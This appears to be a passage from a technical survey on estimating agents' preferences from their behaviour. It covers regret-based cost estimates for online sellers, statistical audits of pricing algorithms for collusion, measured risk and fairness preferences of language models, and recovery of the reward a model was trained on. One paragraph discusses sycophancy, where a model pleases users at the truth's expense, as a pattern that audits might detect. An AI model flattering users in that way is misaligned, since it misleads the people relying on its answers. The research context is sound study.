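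Suppose we record how often each combination of prices $p$ and costs $c$ occurs in the first $N$ rounds, and call this frequency $Z_N(p,c)$. Let $s(p_i,p_{-i})$ be the probability that seller $i$ makes a sale at price $p_i$ when its rivals charge $p_{-i}$. The amount that seller $i$ would have gained with the fixed price $p'$, when its cost was $c_i$, is

$$\sum_{p,\,c_{-i}} \big[s(p',p_{-i})(p'-c_i) - s(p_i,p_{-i})(p_i-c_i)\big]\, Z_N(p,c)$$

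This sum is regret averaged over the recorded frequencies. If regret disappears, the sum cannot stay above zero in the long run for any fixed price, and the reverse also holds. A joint distribution of prices and costs is a Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium if the sum is never positive and the costs occur as often as they really do. "Bayes" refers to the private costs, "correlated" to the possibility that sellers' prices may move together, and "coarse" to the comparison with fixed prices only.

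Lomys and Magnolfi prove that regret vanishes if and only if the recorded frequencies converge to the set of these equilibria. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) had proved a related result in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* for agents whose private information is independent. The frequencies may never settle on a single equilibrium, so the analyst keeps every distribution of costs that could have produced the observed prices, after loosening the inequalities to allow for any remaining regret. The analyst can use guarantees like the one for exponential weights to determine how much to loosen them.

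The researchers first tested the method on two simulated sellers that used a no-regret algorithm. The true costs had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. With 4 million rounds, the 95 per cent confidence region put the mean between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61. With 500,000 rounds, the upper limit for the standard deviation was 9.30, too high to be much use. The algorithm's regret guarantees are very conservative because they have to hold against the worst possible rivals. The sellers' actual regret was about a tenth of the worst-case average, and when the researchers used the simulated regret instead, they got a much smaller region with 100,000 rounds.

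They then applied the method to Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones. They recorded the daily prices of 4,980 sellers from July to December 2023 and estimated costs for the two largest. To compare different phones, they measured each price and cost relative to what a large reseller, Decluttr, charged for the same model. The two sellers' average costs were between 56 and 90 dollars below Decluttr's prices. The table compares their average margins (price minus cost) with those of Gazelle, which buys phones from the public and resells them.

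| Average margin, in dollars | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Gazelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All devices | 21–45 | 25–51 | 108–167 |
| iPhone 13 | 29–53 | 42–69 | 82–136 |
| iPhone 12 | 52–76 | 37–63 | 84–114 |
| iPhone 11 | 52–76 | 32–58 | 58–83 |

Lomys and Magnolfi conclude that the Swappa sellers earn less per phone than Gazelle, especially on newer models. The figures for the iPhone 13 and 12 clearly support this, but for the iPhone 11 the first seller's range overlaps with Gazelle's. The researchers also calculated Gazelle's margins differently, by subtracting its purchase price for a phone, plus 10 to 30 per cent for handling, from its sale price. Gazelle's figure for all devices is an average over the models on its website, which may not match the mix that the Swappa sellers offer.

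The comparison is therefore between two kinds of business, and it doesn't show how much the low-regret assumption matters. Lomys and Magnolfi do not report cost estimates that assume Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium play also satisfies their inequalities, so assuming low regret instead of equilibrium in the same model can only widen the range of possible costs or leave it the same. We don't know whether a standard estimate for Swappa would fall near the middle of the range, or outside it because of some further assumption.

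The narrow ranges also depend on assumptions other than low regret. There was too little data to use the worst-case guarantees, so the researchers assumed that rivals' prices follow a stable pattern and that sellers can tell what other prices would have earned. When they relaxed these assumptions and scaled the guarantees down to match their simulations, the estimated costs were similar, at 66 to 103 dollars below Decluttr's prices. They chose the two largest sellers as the most likely to use pricing software, but did not confirm that either did.

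### Auditing algorithms for collusion

Low regret is a doubtful assumption when a few sellers dominate a market. A seller may give up profit today by keeping its price high, because undercutting a rival would start a price war and reduce its later profit. Regret is calculated as if rivals would not react, so this seller has high regret. An analyst who assumes that its regret is low will overestimate its costs. Lomys and Magnolfi therefore recommend their method mainly for markets with many sellers.

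An audit can use the same inequalities to look for algorithmic collusion. In simulations, sellers that use Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, have often kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. US law generally treats collusion as illegal only if the sellers communicate. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, suggest that regulators could instead require each pricing algorithm to pass a statistical test on its own records. The test checks whether the seller came close to maximising its profit in its market, assuming at least one plausible cost.

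The audit uses a stricter measure called calibrated regret. Instead of comparing the seller's record with one fixed price, it considers every rule $\sigma$ that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged 0.66, charge 0.60". If $x_t(p)$ is the amount the seller would sell at price $p$ in round $t$, $\pi_t$ is the distribution from which it drew its price, and the regulator knows only that the cost lies between $\underline{c}$ and $\bar{c}$, the plausible calibrated regret is

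$$R_* = \min_{c\in[\underline{c},\,\bar{c}]}\;\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_t}\big[(\sigma(p)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p)) - (p-c)\,x_t(p)\big]$$

Because plausible regret is the minimum regret over a range of possible costs, it is never higher than the seller's true regret as long as the true cost is in that range.

Hartline and his co-authors give an example of collusion that ordinary regret would miss. Two sellers compete for buyers whose valuations of each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first seller has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. This earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with any single price, so its ordinary regret is below zero. Yet replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would raise its profit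 on the other buyers from 0.158 to 0.171, and calibrated regret includes this missed gain.

### Records and sample sizes

For each round, the seller must log the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability that its algorithm would choose each possible price. The auditor needs these probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. If an algorithm charges a price in 5 per cent of rounds, the auditor counts each sale at that price as 20, to make up for the rounds in which the algorithm charged a different price.

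These estimates are noisy for prices that the algorithm rarely charges. Suppose 30 per cent of buyers would accept a certain price. If the algorithm charges that price in 5 per cent of rounds, the auditor needs about 59,000 rounds to estimate that share with a standard error of one percentage point using this weighting. If the algorithm charges it in 1 per cent of rounds, the auditor needs about 299,000.

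The 2024 proposal defines "enough data" by two kinds of error. The regulator sets a target level of regret. A seller whose true regret is below the target should pass with high probability, and one whose plausible regret is at least twice the target should fail with high probability. Sellers in between may pass or fail. The original test required the algorithm to occasionally charge every possible price, and the paper describes how to modify existing algorithms to do this.

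A seller might have good reasons never to charge certain prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore drops the requirement to charge them. For prices the seller never charged, the audit assumes the worst outcome compatible with the data, and the seller passes if its regret is still low. For instance, if demand never rises with price, a seller that charges 2.99 but never 3.00 could have sold no more at 3.00 than it did at 2.99.

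### High prices that pass

The refined study also found that an audit can miss high prices when the regulator knows little about costs. Hartline and his co-authors audited simulated Q-learning sellers whose prices had settled above the competitive level. The audit correctly found high regret when the assumed range of costs was narrow and accurate, but its estimate of regret was low when the range extended far beyond the true cost.

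For example, suppose that, given its rivals' prices, a seller that charges $p$ sells to a share $1-p$ of buyers. With cost $c$, its most profitable price is $(1+c)/2$. A seller with a cost of 0.2 should charge 0.60. If it charges 0.75 instead, it loses 0.0225 per round, or 14 per cent of the profit it could have made. If the regulator knows that the cost is between 0.1 and 0.3, the plausible regret is 0.01, so the seller would still fail a strict enough test. If the regulator allows costs of up to 0.6, the plausible regret is zero, because 0.75 is the most profitable price for a seller with a cost of 0.5. More sales data would not narrow the range of possible costs, but invoices from the seller's suppliers might. Hartline and his co-authors therefore suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market.

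Even when a seller's costs are known, low ordinary regret doesn't guarantee low prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that if one seller commits to any no-regret algorithm and a second seller then chooses its own prices even roughly well, prices end up near the monopoly level without either seller having to threaten the other. The 2025 audit paper constructs a market in which both sellers have vanishing ordinary regret and still keep prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of rounds. This is a second reason the paper requires calibrated regret.

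### Profit is an assumption

All of these methods assume that the agent pursues profit, and they estimate one part of that profit, such as the value of a click or the cost of a phone. The earlier studies of mazes and video games compared different kinds of goal. Regret-based estimates don't make this comparison by themselves, and they can assign a value to an agent that has none.

Suppose the bidding agent from the first example wants to win as many auctions as possible without exceeding an average budget, and its current bid uses up that budget. It keeps this bid because the higher one would cost 0.30 dollars more per round, which it can't afford, and the lower one would win less often. The analyst wrongly concludes that a win is worth between 2 and 3 dollars to the agent, when it would pay any price its budget allowed. The developer could distinguish this objective from profit maximisation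 by doubling the budget. An agent that maximises wins would bid more, while one that maximises profit would have no reason to change its bid unless the old budget had limited it.

The low-regret assumption alone does not let an analyst rank candidate objectives. The analyst could write down the regret inequality for each candidate and see which one the agent satisfies with less regret, but regret measured in wins is not comparable with regret measured in dollars. The analyst cannot compare likelihoods either, because the assumption does not give each bid a probability. Ranking the candidates would require a rule for how the agent chooses among its bids while it learns, and the method was meant to avoid that kind of assumption.

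## What preferences have been estimated from language models' choices?

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next, whereas the low-regret assumption gives no probability for any single bid. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster use the scores to estimate how models weigh return against risk.

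Some studies ask the model to choose between two options by writing a single token, A or B. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the model writes that token with probability proportional to $\exp(u_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. This is McFadden's formula, with the logit as the systematic utility and $1/\tau$ as the precision. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the analyst can read the systematic utility directly after running the model once, whereas an economist who studies commuters has to infer it from their choices.

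The equivalence is exact, but it is not evidence of a preference. Any list of positive probabilities can be produced by some set of scores, and a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has a logit for "Paris" too. Logits are evidence of a preference only if a few fixed parameters account for them across many different menus. The study's economic content therefore lies in its consistency tests and in how well one utility function fits.

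### Risk and return

Each prompt offers two investment portfolios and gives the expected return $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each, in per cent. The standard deviation measures how widely the return varies. Buchanan and Foster assume that the model values a portfolio at

$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\beta$ is risk aversion. An agent with a $\beta$ of zero cares only about the expected return, and one with a higher $\beta$ gives up more return to avoid risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, and another returns 14 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. The riskier one is worth $6 - 957\beta$ more, so an agent prefers it if $\beta$ is below about 0.0063.

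Each option's logit is $\kappa V$ plus a constant shared by both options, where $\kappa$ converts utility into logits. At a temperature of 1, $\kappa$ is the precision.

Many language models also favour an option because of where it appears in the list. Buchanan and Foster therefore present every menu twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. If $\Delta u$ is A's lead over B in the original order and $\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}$ is A's lead after the swap, the corrected gap is

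$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)$$

If A leads by 3 in the original order and by 1 after the swap, the corrected gap is 1, and the other 2 units come from A's position.

With $R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2$, the assumed utility implies that $\Delta z = \kappa\,\Delta\mu - \kappa\beta\,\Delta R$. For open-weight models, a linear regression on 680 pairs of menus gives the slopes on $\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta R$, and $\beta$ is minus the second slope divided by the first. The developers of closed models hide the logits, so Buchanan and Foster sampled 20 answers to each of 800 prompts and estimated the slopes by maximum likelihood. They left out menus in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, and chose menus that best separate the effects of the two.

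All twelve models were risk averse. The estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Without position effects, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio in the example 72 per cent of the time, and Ministral would choose it 38 per cent of the time. The precision varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B.

The formula explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps. It explained only 48 to 71 per cent on randomly drawn menus, although the estimates of $\beta$ changed by at most 12 per cent. A single number therefore describes a model's average attitude to risk better than it explains individual choices.

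### Identical and irrelevant options

When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability every time. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. Buchanan and Foster measure this with an index that is 1 if both labels are equally likely and 0 if one label gets all the probability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84, but most models scored below 0.1.

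They argue that this does no economic harm, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios. When higher return came with higher risk, the open-weight models picked the same position in both orders in 14 per cent of cases. When the two portfolios had equal estimated utility, the models did so in 42 per cent. Swapping the options removes this bias from the estimate, but a user who asks only once doesn't get that correction.

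The models also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, some of them severely. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals, and measured the change $D$ in the log odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. Their index is $2/(1 + e^{|D|})$, which is 1 if the odds stay the same. It ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, a change of about 17 per cent.

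A logit model assumes that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. In the earlier example of the red and blue buses, a commuter with fixed tastes breaks this assumption because the random shocks to the two buses are correlated. Here the sampling program draws independent shocks, and the odds change instead because the third portfolio changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits for the first two. The utilities therefore depend on the menu, and parameters estimated from pairs may not predict a choice from three options, let alone from a page of fifty products.

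However, the index is a poor way to rank the models, because the same change in utility changes the odds more when the precision $\kappa$ is high. Dividing the log-odds change by $\kappa$ gives the rough size of the distortion in percentage points of return, which is about 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure, Llama, which has the best score on the index, is distorted more than Gemma, which has the worst.

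### Installing a preference and measuring it

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether their method recovers a known preference. They fine-tuned (further trained) two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to make the logit gaps match those implied by a chosen $\beta$. The target was 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, for one version and 0.0045 for the other. Before fine-tuning, the model's estimated $\beta$ was 0.0091. After fine-tuning, the estimates on menus left out of the training were 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively.

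Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but their standard errors put both slightly outside. The misses are too small to matter to an investor. A larger limitation, as in the firefly experiment, is that the agent fits the estimator's assumptions by design. Its training made its logits follow the same quadratic formula.

The experiment also shows that an agent can have the intended risk aversion and still choose inconsistently. Versions trained with a simpler objective reached the same targets, but scored only 0.59 and 0.36 on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Penalizing several kinds of inconsistency during training raised these scores to 0.80 and 0.95.

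### Models that reason first

These estimates all describe models that answer immediately, whereas many models now reason at length before they act. In a smaller check, Buchanan and Foster had four open-weight models explain their reasoning before choosing. Estimated risk aversion fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. The position effect grew stronger in all four, and in Qwen it switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second.

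Reasoning also makes the logits harder to interpret. The final logits give the probability of each answer after only one of the many chains of reasoning the model could have written. To estimate the overall probability of choosing A, the analyst has to sample many chains and average the probabilities, which largely removes the advantage of reading the utility directly.

### Sharing money

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, estimated how much open-weight models care about equal outcomes. They used a version of the dictator game in which the model offers another player a share $p$ of a pot of money. If the other player rejects the offer, the model keeps everything, so a selfish player has no reason to offer anything. The assumed value of an offer is

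$$v(p) = (1-p) - g\max(1-2p,\,0) - h\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

where $g$ measures dislike of getting more than the other player and $h$ dislike of getting less. The researchers turned these values into probabilities with a softmax rule over offers in steps of 10 per cent, and estimated $g$, $h$ and the amount of noise by maximum likelihood.

Most of the models offered about half. The estimates of $g$ ranged from about 1.5 to 3.7, except for Llama 4 Maverick's, which was 0.17. Cook and colleagues cite average human values of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two parameters, and conclude that most models are more averse to inequality than people are. They could not estimate the parameters for Gemma 3 because it always offered nothing.

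The sizes of these estimates are unreliable because offers in this game cannot determine all three parameters. As the offer increases, the value rises at a rate of $2g - 1$ below an even split and falls at a rate of $1 + 2h$ above it. The choice probabilities depend only on these two rates divided by the noise, so the offers determine two quantities, which is too few to identify three parameters. For OLMo 2, the published values of 3.68 for $g$, 1.10 for $h$ and 0.37 for the noise imply the same behaviour as 1.49, zero and 0.12. The offers still support part of the conclusion, because a model that most often offers half must have a $g$ above 0.5, which is higher than either human average.

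Some offers may also reflect a misunderstanding. Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40 per cent was that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. That is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but not in this game. If Phi 4 confused the two games, the analyst has mistaken a false belief for a taste for equality.

Cook and colleagues then described the same payoffs as other scenarios. When a landlord was deciding how much to cut a tenant's rent, OLMo 2 suggested about 22 per cent and Phi 4 about 16 per cent, compared with about half in the original game. When a currency trader was deciding on a discount, both Llama 4 models offered nothing. A change of scenario alone does not prove inconsistency, because a person might reasonably be more generous to a friend than to a bank. But the offers hardly changed when the buyer was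 the user's best friend instead of an acquaintance.

Changing the model's role had a large effect too. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 per cent when it advised the player and about 44 per cent when it was the player. However, only the advice prompt says that the player wants as many points as possible, which could explain much of the difference.

The researchers also tried to change the models' preferences. Giving a model a fictional person's biography made little difference, except for Gemma 3. Control vectors worked better. These are directions in a model's internal activity, which the researchers found by comparing prompts for a "rationally optimizing agent" with prompts for a "fair and equitable agent". Adding such a vector moved offers in the dictator game towards zero or towards half, depending on its sign, even though the researchers had built it from the currency prompts.

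### Waiting for a better job

To estimate patience, Cook and colleagues used a standard model of job search. An unemployed worker receives a benefit $b$ each day, along with a job offer at a random wage $w$. Accepting an offer means earning that wage every day from then on. The best plan is to accept any wage above some threshold $w^*$, which satisfies

$$w^* = b + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(w - w^*,\,0)\big]$$

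where $\delta$ is the discount factor, including the chance of surviving to the next day. Suppose the benefit is 100 dollars and wages average 150 with a standard deviation of 30. A worker who holds out for 150 has a discount factor of about 0.81, while one who accepts anything above 120 has a discount factor of about 0.38.

The researchers first checked whether each model had a threshold. A model passed if a switch from rejecting to accepting fit its choices better than a constant acceptance rate, with errors in fewer than half the cases on each side of the switch. The larger models usually passed, but Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost everything. Where the researchers could find a matching discount factor, the averages were between about 0.2 and 0.8, which is low by human standards. At 0.8 a day, income three days away is worth about half as much as income today.

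Seven of the eight models may have used a rule of thumb based on the benefit and the average wage. The prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income, so a model that followed this instruction would discount later income only for the risk of dying. A higher risk of death should also make the worker accept lower wages, but for these seven models it did not reliably change the threshold. If they did use a rule of thumb, the estimate would reflect limited planning rather than impatience.

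The estimated discount factor also failed the test that Lucas's argument suggests. A structural parameter should stay the same when the benefit or the average wage changes, but Phi 4's estimate fell when the benefit was higher and rose when the average wage was higher. The wording of the problem changed the estimates even more. When Cook and colleagues described it as selling a financial asset, the estimates were about 0.18 for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.58 for Phi 4. When they described it as a job search, the order reversed, with estimates of about 0.64 for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.20 for Phi 4.

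### Honesty and kindness

Some trade-offs involve no money. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied how models balance honesty against kindness, using a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people in 2020. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The language model learns the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The probability of reply $u$ when the true rating is $s$ is proportional to

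$$\exp\!\Big(\lambda\,\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)\big]\Big)$$

The informational utility $U_{\text{inf}}$ is higher if a listener can infer the true rating from the reply. Since people are assumed to like good news, the social utility $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the rating the listener would infer. The presentational utility $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the reply makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. That balance is another parameter, $\phi$, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty.

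Calling a one-star cake "not amazing" gives the listener some information but is gentler than calling it bad, and people who want to be both honest and kind often choose such replies. Counting honest replies would not show whether the speaker wanted to spare the listener's feelings or to appear considerate. The estimated weights are meant to separate these motives.

When given no instructions about goals, versions of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models that reasoned before answering had a $\phi$ about 0.2 higher than versions that did not. Reasoning may not be the cause, because GPT-4o was compared with o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5, and these models may differ in other ways. When Murthy and colleagues told the models to be informative or to be kind, the estimates moved in the expected direction, and by more than estimates for people given the same instructions.

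Models told to make someone feel good had a low $\phi$, a high presentational weight and low weights on both information and social utility. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. They did not test models trained to be sycophantic, so we don't know whether the pattern could be used to detect a model that flatters without instructions.

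The researchers also tracked how the estimated weights changed during training. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using every combination of two preference datasets and two algorithms. The estimated weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Data that emphasised following instructions and telling the truth led to a higher informational weight, while data that emphasised harmlessness led to a higher social weight. But the initial model affected the weights more than the data or the algorithm did, and Qwen kept a higher informational weight than Llama throughout.

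Each combination was trained for only one pass through the preference data, and longer training might have reduced the influence of the initial model. The two algorithms may also have looked alike because one of them used a reward model trained partly on both datasets.

The list of motives comes from research on people. If a language model chooses replies for some other reason, such as how often a phrase appears in reviews, the procedure will still divide its behaviour among the three weights. In a weak test, the fitted weights predicted held-out replies better than randomly drawn weights did.

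### Beliefs about opponents

A player's choice in a game depends on what it values and what it expects others to do. One approach is to fix the payoffs and estimate how many steps ahead the player reasons. Suppose a level-0 player always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors. A level-1 player expects rock and chooses paper, a level-2 player expects paper and chooses scissors, and a level-3 player expects scissors and chooses rock. An analyst therefore cannot distinguish level 3 from level 0, however many games they watch.

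*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) addresses this identification problem with games in which different levels lead to different actions. The researchers estimated the depth of reasoning of four language models, up to level 10, using one new game structure and three adapted classic games.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, estimated precision instead. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows a softmax rule and correctly expects the others to do the same. The paper worked out this equilibrium for four games and placed the language models' estimated precision on a scale calibrated to human data. A low estimate could mean that the player chose carelessly or that it had mistaken beliefs about its opponent.

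Examining a model's internal activity can help distinguish the two. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) searched the internal activity of three open-weight models for information about an opponent's strategy. It found gaps between what the models had observed, what they believed and what they did. An analyst who assumes that a model acts on its beliefs may therefore infer the wrong beliefs from its actions.

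### How wording changes the estimates

The studies of portfolios, sharing, job search and polite speech all assume that the model's preferences depend on the outcomes in the prompt, not on how they are worded. Buchanan and Foster test this assumption most cleanly, by rewording the portfolio prompt without changing the scenario, the role or the numbers. One version used a compact, table-like layout, and the other replaced a few words with synonyms. The table shows the estimated risk aversion of the seven open-weight models.

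| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Every estimate is positive, so the direction of the preference is more stable than its size. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is strongly risk averse under the original wording but almost indifferent to risk in the compact layout. In the earlier portfolio example, both Llama and Ministral would prefer the safer portfolio under the original wording and the riskier one under either alternative. The standard errors don't capture this variation because they only measure how precise an estimate is under one wording.

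*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a study in which larger and more recent models had more stable preferences than smaller and older ones. The table only partly supports this. Gemma 4 31B has the most stable preferences, but Qwen 3 8B is more stable than the larger Qwen 3 14B.

An analyst can account for prompt wording by estimating an average preference and a separate shift for each version of the prompt. If the shifts are small, the average is a reasonable guide to behaviour under a new wording. If they are as large as Llama 3.1 8B's, a developer who wants to know how the model will invest has to estimate its risk aversion with the prompts it will receive.

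## Can the reward a language model was trained on be recovered from its text?

Nobody had written down most of the preferences in the previous section, so researchers could not check their estimates against a true value. But developers train many language models on an explicit reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of two responses is better, and developers train a reward model, a program that scores responses, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. An outsider normally sees only the responses, but researchers who train a model on a reward they chose can test whether that reward can be recovered from the responses alone.

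### Why the task looks tractable

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, which here means the model as it was before this stage of training. Call the base model $\pi_0$, the reward $R$ and the weight on the penalty $\beta$. For each prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $y$ is a whole response and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, so we can rewrite the expression as

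$$-\beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\ln Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the first term depends on $\pi$. It is never positive, and it reaches zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - \ln Z(x)$$

The log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the base model is therefore the reward divided by the penalty weight $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt. Zeng and colleagues derive the same policy from a discrete choice model in which a decision maker is penalized for departing from a default. The policy is the softmax rule with a precision of $1/\beta$, except that each response is also weighted by its probability under the base model.

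Suppose the base model writes a certain polite reply with probability 0.02 and a certain rude one with probability 0.01. After training, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.001. The log-ratios are 0.69 and −2.30, which differ by 3.00. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward for the polite reply was 0.30 higher than for the rude one. An analyst can compute all four probabilities exactly if both models have open weights.

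### What breaks the formula

The formula describes the best policy, but training only approximates that policy by improving the model on sampled responses. If developers stop training early, when the polite reply has a probability of 0.03 and the rude one 0.005, the same calculation gives a reward difference of 0.11 instead of 0.30.

Some training has no drift penalty. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a standard set-up for reasoning models in which a response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average. Any policy that produces only correct responses is optimal, however it divides its probability among them. Two correct responses could therefore have very different log-ratios despite earning the same reward.

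The analyst also needs the right base model, which is the version from just before training on the reward. Developers often train a model on example answers first. An analyst who compares the final model with a version from before that step will mistake habits learned from the examples for part of the reward.

Prompts unlike those used in training cause a further problem. If developers trained a model to avoid toxic language using comments from internet forums, the reward was never applied to its responses to requests for computer code. The log-ratios on those responses therefore show how the training happened to carry over.

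None of these failures makes the formula stop working, because any two models have log-ratios. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the difference in log-probability between Llama and Gemma, base models from two different companies, as an implicit reward. This is a useful way to describe how the two differ, although nobody made one from the other by training it on a reward. (The raw differences also needed reweighting, because tokens that both models almost never write distorted them.)

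### The first reconstructions

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) carried out the first study of this kind, *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. To recover that reward, they fitted a single linear layer on top of the language model's internal representation of the text to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin.

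On 500 held-out sentences, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. These figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because Joselowitz and colleagues fitted the rewards to online comments that people had already labelled as toxic or non-toxic, using them as a stand-in for the output of a perfectly trained model. The test therefore mainly shows that a linear layer can learn to detect toxicity. An appendix also reports that the smaller model's reward correctly classified only half of the toxic test sentences and 99 per cent of the others, which would imply an accuracy of about 75 per cent.

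When the original training had failed to make the 70-million-parameter model less toxic, the recovered reward was right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. This is the expected result if the trained model's text contains no information about the reward.

Different rewards also fitted about equally well. Of 60 versions of the reward saved during fitting, eight classified sentences with similar accuracy, but some of the eight gave toxic text large penalties while others gave non-toxic text large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a new task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which reward the model was trained on.

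### A distribution over rewards

A year later, several of the same researchers replaced the single estimate with a probability distribution. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, to avoid toxic text. They used a toxicity classifier as the reward, along with a drift penalty. They then gave each base model and its trained version the same prompts and paired the two responses, each about 20 tokens long. The prompts came from a public collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations.

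The reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(y) = \theta\cdot\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ averages the language model's internal states over the response. The probability that the trained model's response $y^+$ beats the base model's response $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-))\big)}$$

with $\alpha$ fixed in advance. Bou and colleagues start from a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight in $\theta$, and update it in five rounds of new pairs.

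The average recovered reward ranked the trained model's response above the base model's in 75 per cent of test pairs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model. Even the exact log-ratio would misrank some pairs, because both models often write harmless text. In a second experiment, the reward was a model of how helpful people find a response, and the figure was about 73 per cent for both sizes.

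The distribution narrowed with each round, which Bou and colleagues interpret as progress in identifying the reward. They measure its width by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of the 1-billion-parameter model's internal states, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell by only about 16 per cent. Accuracy on pairs was 76.0 per cent after one round and 75.2 per cent after five, although the five-round reward was better at classifying individual responses as toxic or non-toxic.

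More data would also narrow the distribution if the model of the reward were wrong, as with the assumed discount factor in an earlier section. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the analyst processes the data in one batch or in five. The extra narrowing must therefore come from additional data or from the approximation that Bou and colleagues used to make the calculation feasible.

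### Warnings on unfamiliar prompts

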